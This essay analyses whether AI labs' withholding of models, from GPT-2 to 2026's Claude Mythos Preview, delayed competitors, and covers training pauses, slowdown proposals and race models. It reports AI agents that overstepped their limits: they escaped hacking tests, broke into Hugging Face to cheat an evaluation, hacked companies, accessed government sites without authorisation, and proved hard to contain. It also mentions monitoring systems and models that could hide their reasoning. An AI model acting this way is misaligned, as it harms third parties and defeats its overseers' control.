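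Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

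Anthropic restricted the release because attackers as well as defenders could use the model's skill at finding software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps including some developers who would not deploy them safely. A restricted release would let defenders repair software before that happened. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

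Anthropic did not claim to be slowing a race. In the same announcement, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI technology, which is an argument for moving faster than some competitors.

Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. But people still had to verify, report and repair each flaw, which took longer than finding it, so a short head start helped defenders less than one might expect from the number of discoveries.

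Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic kept a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, for selected partners. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or drafted the 2 June post before they were ready. It may also have lowered its standard because similar models were reaching the market, but there is no direct evidence of that.

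The United States government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, however, Anthropic was offering a newer Mythos model to approved security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. Glasswing's members became part of this programme.

### How soon other developers matched Mythos Preview

Estimates of how long rivals needed to catch up with Mythos Preview range from zero to many months, depending on the test and on which developers are included. The shortest estimates come from simple tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave the model a range of isolated security exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reported that on one of the easier levels, Mythos Preview was broadly comparable to models that were already public, including OpenAI's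 GPT-5.4.

Mythos Preview stood out on longer tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could attack well-defended systems.

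OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It became the second model to finish the simulation, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported, and in AISI's May figures it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models were equally good, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Still, OpenAI clearly had a roughly similar model within weeks.

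By mid-May, Anthropic had a better version of Mythos Preview. AISI found that it finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, as well as a second simulation that no model had completed before (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). So although GPT-5.5 may have matched the model Anthropic announced in April, OpenAI had not necessarily caught up with Anthropic. A developer can keep improving a model while withholding it, so outsiders may be comparing a rival's product with an old version.

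On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5 had already been public for almost six weeks, but Anthropic was predicting when such models would become common, not when the first would appear.

Models with downloadable weights matter most for misuse, because their developers cannot control who uses them or withdraw them later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes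 gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), an AISI official estimated the gap at perhaps five to seven months.

If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model would match it between early August and early November 2026. Moonshot AI's July model, Kimi K3, had not matched it. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 to be the best downloadable model on offensive security tasks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with such tasks without refusing.

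### How much of the catch-up time restraint caused

These figures show when others caught up, not how much Anthropic's decision delayed them. If OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's restraint kept the capability from the public for 16 days but did not slow OpenAI. If an open release on 7 April would have alarmed OpenAI into launching on 16 April, restraint delayed OpenAI by a week. The catch-up time is 16 days in both cases because it depends only on the actual dates.

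OpenAI was almost certainly already developing GPT-5.5. Developers need months to train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI cannot have built it in response to the April announcement, or even to the March leak. Progress across the field also makes this likely. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's security abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Two companies that make a similar jump within weeks of each other have probably been working along similar lines for some time.

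The evidence that restraint caused a delay is better for GPT-2, since Hugging Face and AI21 Labs said they were following OpenAI's example. But they delayed only publication. They and others continued to train large models, so OpenAI's example kept those models from the public but did not stop other developers from learning to build them.

Anthropic's restriction could have slowed competitors by denying them answers they might have used for distillation. For nine weeks, the Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude could not have signed up for Mythos Preview through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic evidently still worried about copying when it released Fable 5. ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards covered certain distillation-related requests as well as dangerous ones.

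Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence that a lack of such answers can hold a developer back. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on security tasks. One plausible reason is that a model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses. But Kimi K3 came out after Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so its weakness could be due to the safeguards on those public models rather than the earlier restriction on Mythos Preview. A better test would compare how long downloadable models take to match Mythos Preview and to match models that were public from the start. Even that test would be imperfect, because developers could learn from GPT-5.5 instead of Mythos Preview.

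The restriction also affected competitors unequally. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all develop their own AI models, had access to Mythos Preview as launch partners. OpenAI and the Chinese developers were not launch partners.

There is less evidence that the announcement spurred rivals on. They learned from it that such a capability was achievable, as they partly had from the leak in March, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.5's launch date or marketing in response. By early June, OpenAI had a version called GPT-5.5 Cyber, which Figueiredo mentioned alongside Mythos. OpenAI could have made it in response to Glasswing, but it had reason to offer a special version of a model this good at security work anyway. With GPT-2, by contrast, Leahy himself said that OpenAI's secrecy had encouraged him.

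| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | 7 April 2026 |
| Stated reason for withholding | Fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Who had access in the meantime | The public, to smaller versions; four named research partners, to the full model | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more |
| First comparable public model from someone else | The Brown students' copy, after just over six months | GPT-5.5, after 16 days |
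| Developer's own general release | Full model, after almost nine months | Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, after nine weeks |
| Comparable downloadable model | 4 to 7 months, by Shevlane's estimate | 4 to 7 months, if AISI's general estimate applies |
| Evidence that restraint delayed others | Strong for publication, since several groups chose to wait; none for training | Weak; OpenAI was probably on course already |
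| Evidence that the announcement spurred others | Leahy's own account | Only the timing of OpenAI's products |

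## Paused, shelved and internal-only models in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training or postponed releases at least six times. They attributed these decisions to unsafe behaviour by their own models or to security, not to the effect on competitors. In the same months, the heads of both companies called for the whole industry to slow down, and some of the companies' employees came to doubt that the strongest models could ever be released safely.

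The holds followed a series of break-ins. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal tests and hacked companies.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held | Stated reason |
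|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Stronger safety controls after the Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Alignment and security |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Agents had exceeded their instructions |
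| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| October to November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for six weeks | Alignment, and protecting the model's weights |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Improving safety |

The August entries come from OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The training environments Anthropic paused are simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

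OpenAI's September pause came after it disclosed that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quoted the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". He also quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it, but such an agent may also try to get around restrictions its owner set deliberately.

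On 18 November OpenAI explained the pauses and the Astra delay. According to Inc. Russia, the company had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards. It had also introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly. By 26 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, so the public waited at most about two months for a newer Astra.

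A company that shelves a finished model loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, while a company that pauses training falls behind on its next model. Of these holds, OpenAI's September pause set back the company's own work the most, because it also stopped most internal use of OpenAI's best models with tools.

### Calls to slow the whole industry

In July, employees of AI companies who wanted controls on the pace of AI development published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They could not commit their employers to holding back a model.

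Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. In a passage quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which their models become more capable. He added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators.

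Although evaluators do not slow anything by themselves, they could make an agreement to slow down easier to keep by giving each company some independent evidence of whether its rivals were complying. Without that evidence, a company that waits has to trust its competitors, which is the difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow evaluators in at least some form. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also support the slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose it.

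Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model of its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument if the danger lies in particular faulty models, since each company can fix its own. But it does not address competitive pressure, which puts any company that delays at a disadvantage while the others carry on.

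The United States government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes the companies as promising to "self-police". None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Huang said if models proved unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", but he called the current fears a distraction and did not see them as a reason to regulate.

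### A proposed limit on what companies train

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

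A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code it had not trained on, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

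These differences look small. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. Scores of 0.76 and 0.69 correspond to about 47% and 50%. Pachocki argues that the measure is worth watching because modest improvements in prediction have come with quite new abilities.

He also listed its weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Companies test on different data, and perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Reasoning step by step before answering can also make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still greatly improve its models through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August.

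PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories were not directly comparable, and that Pachocki named no first limit or date. Pachocki suggested a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning as one possible milestone for lifting a limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he did not settle on a milestone or who would verify it. Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped the field could agree on limits. Early coverage did not mention any other developer agreeing.

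OpenAI's only unilateral step was to publish its scores. Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage. Publishing the scores may also harm everyone else. In *Racing to the precipice*, the model of an AI race that OpenAI cited in 2023, teams that know more about each other's capabilities tend to take more risks. Pachocki also gave rivals a score to aim for and a reason to expect that reaching it would be worthwhile.

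Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, cited both this concern and commercial sensitivity in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that full disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

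In 2026 Anthropic applied the argument it had made about Claude in 2022 to research findings rather than to a model. A company can make that argument sincerely and still benefit from the secrecy, because it also has commercial reasons to withhold a method that would speed up others.

### Employees who doubt that internal models can be released

On 24 November Axios published an article based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

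Employees were also debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies for good. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and mentioned the delay in training a recent model.

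Nobody outside the companies can check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and the models are private. But an unusually large number of people gave similar accounts, and neither company denied having models it considered unready for release. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and that Senator Brian Schatz called waiting until the next year to act "absolutely indefensible".

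OpenAI's answer is about releases, while Anthropic's acknowledges that a model can do harm before it is released. METR made the same point almost two years earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Testing before sale works well for products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but it gives much less protection if the developer's own use of a model is also dangerous.

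### How much an unreleased model speeds up its owner

The main objection to withholding a model to avoid acceleration is that the company may still use it for AI research. Keeping a strong model private gives competitors less reason to hurry, but using it internally speeds up the company itself, which may then build an even stronger model sooner than it otherwise would have.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence on how large this effect could be. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, looked at results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A single point means little by itself, but the rate of points gained per year measures how fast models are improving.

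Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. On the simplest reading, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and other factors added about 0.2 times.

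Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 to reflect its overall uncertainty. It warned that the index may exaggerate improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

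Evidence from other companies also suggests caution. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show that it is far less capable at messy, real research tasks than benchmarks imply. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published enough detail, so his argument casts doubt on benchmarks in general more than on METR's account of Anthropic's staff and methods.

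Even if METR's central estimate is right, it does not measure the benefit of withholding models, because Anthropic's researchers would still have used AI if the company had released every model as soon as it was ready. The objection depends on how much more an unreleased model helps them than the best public one would, and the published evidence on that is poor. In informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

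Suppose unreleased models make a company's research 10% faster than released ones would (the figure is invented). Over a year the company would gain about five weeks, a lot when its closest competitors are only a few months behind. If those competitors have private models that help them as much, no company gains on the others and the whole frontier advances about five weeks further. The public would see little of this at first.

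METR thought the benefit could become much larger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

### How far internal models are ahead

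In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used METR's chart to estimate how far the public was behind Anthropic. For each day from late February to late September, he compared the AECI score of the best model available to most Anthropic employees with that of the best public model. He put the average gap at about 5 points, or 4.5 to 5.4 depending on what he counted.

Converting points into time requires a rate of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks (5 ÷ 29 × 52), and Brinton's range is eight to ten weeks. Progress was slower before October 2025. If METR's ratio of 1.9 is right, the rate was then about 15 points a year, and the same gap would have been about 17 weeks.

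dprkay found a gap of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks. This does not contradict Brinton, because dprkay looked at just two internal models, which shared dates with public ones and were probably different versions of the same underlying models. Brinton's average also covers the spring, when staff already had an early Mythos Preview. It was about 15 weeks from late February until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, which is half of Brinton's period. His average is therefore a fair description of those seven months, but it depends heavily on one restricted model and may not be typical.

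The gap also affects what outsiders can learn about the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. dprkay found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration of about 1.6 times also fits the data well.

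### Allowing only released models in AI research

Brinton proposed that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research and development. He argued that the delay between internal use and release hides progress from the public and needlessly worsens the race. He conceded that his rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but said it would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China.

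The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested something similar as a change to a proposal of Amodei's. Amodei wanted companies to wait, perhaps 60 days, before using a new model to train its successor. Patel would start counting only when the company releases the model (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). If a company finished a model on 1 March and released it on 1 May, a 60-day wait would let it start training a successor with the model on 30 April under Amodei's version and on 30 June under Patel's. Brinton's rule would allow the model's use in research from 1 May. If the company never released the model, Amodei's version would still let it use the model to train a successor, but Patel's version and Brinton's rule would not.

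Patel argued that releasing a powerful model is risky but using it to build a more powerful one is riskier, so a company that is not convinced the public can use a model safely should not use it to build the next one. He also expected the gap to grow without a rule, because new models may become unpopular if they replace workers, and a company may come to value reaching superintelligence first more than selling access to its current models. He cited a leaked investor letter estimating that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

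Whether public or internal use is riskier can depend on where the danger comes from. A model that can find software flaws might be dangerous if millions of strangers can use it, and much less so if access is limited to a few hundred employees whose work the company monitors. Patel's argument is more convincing when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a model that hides its reasoning could do more damage by influencing the training of its successor than by answering customers' questions.

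Either rule would also give a company a new reason to release early. If its researchers needed a model to keep up with a competitor, each week of safety testing would delay their work as well as its sales. The release would then prompt competitors to respond and let them learn from the model, which Anthropic had tried to avoid in 2022. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Holding releases back gives Chinese developers fewer new models to learn from without slowing American companies' own progress. Brinton's rule would give Chinese developers newer models to copy, so his claim that the United States could keep its lead is plausible only if the rule slows American research very little or companies find a way to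 prevent copying.

Enforcing the rule would also be difficult. Safety researchers need to study a model before its release, and their work can be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A company might also release a model at a very high price or with strict limits while its staff used an unrestricted version. Regulators would have to decide whether a company that releases Fable 5 may do research with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

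AdamYedidia found Patel's case convincing but doubted that a period of public use without problems would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor. Customers would mostly give the model ordinary tasks, and it might behave well on those but differently when it could shape the next model. AdamYedidia would have preferred to stop frontier progress altogether. Pachocki's limits come closer to that than Brinton's rule does, because a company that kept to them could not train a model beyond the limit even for internal use.

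## Whether holding back slowed anyone

A developer's restraint slowed its rivals if they reached some step later than they would have done after a release. If *T*(hold) is the date when they reached it, and *T*(release) is the date when they would have reached it after a release, the delay is

*D* = *T*(hold) − *T*(release)

Only the first date is known, so every value of *D* depends on a guess about what would have followed a launch that never happened. Catch-up times can't replace that guess because they compare two actual dates. The answer also depends on which development is being measured. Withholding a chatbot might delay other companies' chatbots by months but much more advanced AI by only a few days.

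### How long Anthropic postponed the boom

ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and rival products when it launched on 30 November 2022. If Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August with the same effect, then keeping it private delayed the rush by three months. This fits Amodei's estimate of a few months.

Suppose that rumours of Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT two months earlier than it otherwise would have. The two-month figure is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that the rumours sped up the launch at all.

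| What Anthropic does | When the boom starts |
|---|---|
| Launches Claude when it is ready | End of August 2022 |
| Withholds Claude, but word gets out | 30 November 2022 |
| Withholds Claude in complete secrecy | End of January 2023 |
| Never builds Claude | End of January 2023 |

Withholding Claude still delayed the boom by three months compared with launching it. The rumour does not affect that comparison, because ChatGPT's launch date is the same whatever caused it. But the boom came two months earlier than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude. Defenders who credit Anthropic with a delay and critics who blame it for an acceleration can therefore both be right, because they are comparing what happened with different alternatives.

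In the comments on Anthropic's *Core views*, one reader estimated a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If the effect was two months, a 30% chance of it gives an expected effect of about 18 days. Another commenter replied that launching ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision, and ranked a developer's options from least to most likely to speed up the field: not building a model, keeping it completely secret, letting competitors learn of it, demonstrating it in public, and releasing it. The first two options have the same date in the table, but the dates would differ if Anthropic used a secret model to speed up its own research.

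The rumours about Claude could have brought the boom forward by three and a half months at most, if Christiano is right about why ChatGPT had such an impact. He argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that people had greatly underestimated what language models could do. He expected them to realise this anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release", which came three and a half months after ChatGPT. The limit applies even if the rumours were OpenAI's only reason to launch in November, but it would be somewhat higher if GPT-4 itself would have taken longer without ChatGPT.

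The three-month estimate for withholding Claude is sensitive to when Anthropic could have launched and who would have noticed.

| If Anthropic had launched Claude | The boom would have started | Delay from withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of May, with the same effect as ChatGPT | End of May | 6 months |
| At the end of August, with the same effect as ChatGPT | End of August | 3 months |
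| At the end of August, with only OpenAI reacting, by launching in mid-October | Mid-October | 1.5 months |
| At the end of August, with nobody reacting | 30 November | None |

The May date is the least likely, because Anthropic may have had only an early version of Claude by then. The other three outcomes are harder to choose between. Anthropic was little known and could not have paid for tens of millions of users, so it would probably have admitted people from a waiting list. But a limited release could still have attracted wide attention, as GPT-3's did through its users' demonstrations, and a chatbot is easier to show off than an interface for programmers. If the three August outcomes have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, in the order of the table, the average delay is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.65 months, or about seven weeks. These chances are also invented, but a delay between zero and three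 months seems more reasonable than either extreme.

### What an earlier boom does to the arrival of advanced AI

Delaying a boom by seven weeks does not delay every later advance by as much, because progress also depends on chips, trained researchers and ideas, and some of the money would have arrived anyway. In early 2023, Christiano and a critic tried to estimate how the arrival date of artificial general intelligence would have changed if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

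The critic first treated ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that much of this money would have come later anyway, so it made more sense to ask how many dollars had moved forward and by how long. The critic then explained that he was using a very broad count of total AI investment in 2023, $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted the resulting increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that it might bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by one to four weeks.

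The critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending, so each dollar would count for perhaps three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to race dynamics, which would raise the average estimate. Another participant thought the investment total was far too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase.

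Part of the disagreement was about how much any single event can matter. Christiano complained that people credit so many launches, discoveries and decisions with large effects that the total far exceeds the variation to be explained. He later conceded that he should have added variances rather than effect sizes. If 100 independent events each shift investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion, not the $1 trillion that comes from adding the effect sizes. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect and still left plenty of room for other causes.

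These guesses can be scaled to Claude. If cancelling ChatGPT would have postponed the boom by three and a half months, until GPT-4, then a three-month postponement would have about six-sevenths of the effect. That would delay general AI by roughly one to three weeks on Christiano's figures and seven to 14 weeks on the critic's. For the average delay of 1.65 months, the ranges are about half a week to two weeks and four to eight weeks. Christiano said he had not thought much about his estimate, and the critic's multiplier was also a guess, so these ranges mainly show that the delay would probably be weeks rather than years.

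Both men thought the number of companies in the race might matter more than the date. The critic worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and that regulation would be harder once they had committed to competing. Withholding Claude could have prevented this only if the two companies had used the extra months to decide against competing, and there is no sign that they would have.

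### How much of GPT-4's seven months slowed rivals

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it seven months later. If it needed *P* months to test and tune the model for launch, then it deliberately waited for 7 − *P* months. Rivals were also responding to ChatGPT, so suppose that each month's wait for GPT-4 delayed them by a fraction *f* of a month. The delay to rivals is then

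*D* = *f* × (7 − *P*)

| Preparation GPT-4 needed | Deliberate wait | Delay if rivals respond only to GPT-4 (*f* = 1) | Delay if they respond mostly to ChatGPT (*f* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | None | None |
| 5.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |

OpenAI's description of its work suggests that *P* was large. The early model refused harmless requests and hedged too much, so training it to be cautious was not enough. OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade its own refusals against written rules, and to correct false statements in its answers, which produced new training data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, accuracy rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Customers would have wanted most of these improvements whether or not OpenAI was worried about a race.

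OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4 using flagged ChatGPT answers that did not exist before 30 November, so it could not have finished this version before December. It could still have released a less accurate version before then, like the one Microsoft later launched in Bing.

*f* depends on which step rivals were trying to reach. It is zero for their first chatbots, because Google and Baidu had announced theirs by early February, before GPT-4 launched. It may be much higher for models as good as GPT-4, since the launch gave competitors a new target, but Google and Anthropic didn't release such models until early 2024. Seeing GPT-4 in December instead of March would have helped them little if the supply of chips set their schedule, though it might have helped a great deal if they were waiting for managers to approve a bigger training run.

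OpenAI may have slowed rivals a little by holding GPT-4, but it probably sped them up more by launching ChatGPT with a weaker model. If the boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4 in March, ChatGPT brought it forward by three and a half months, longer than the longest deliberate wait in the table.

OpenAI had finished preparing the model it released by 14 March, so the further six months that the forecasters considered would have been an entirely deliberate delay. With *f* at one-third, waiting until September would have delayed rivals' comparable models by two months. That is still a guess, but it is twice the largest figure for the same *f* in the table.

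### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Even if a release doesn't make competitors faster, it could make them less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues model when this happens. In their model, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

The model also gives each team a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, ability matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so when *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

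With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability does best by choosing a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a level higher than its lead, the team behind could win by dropping its precautions.

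| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

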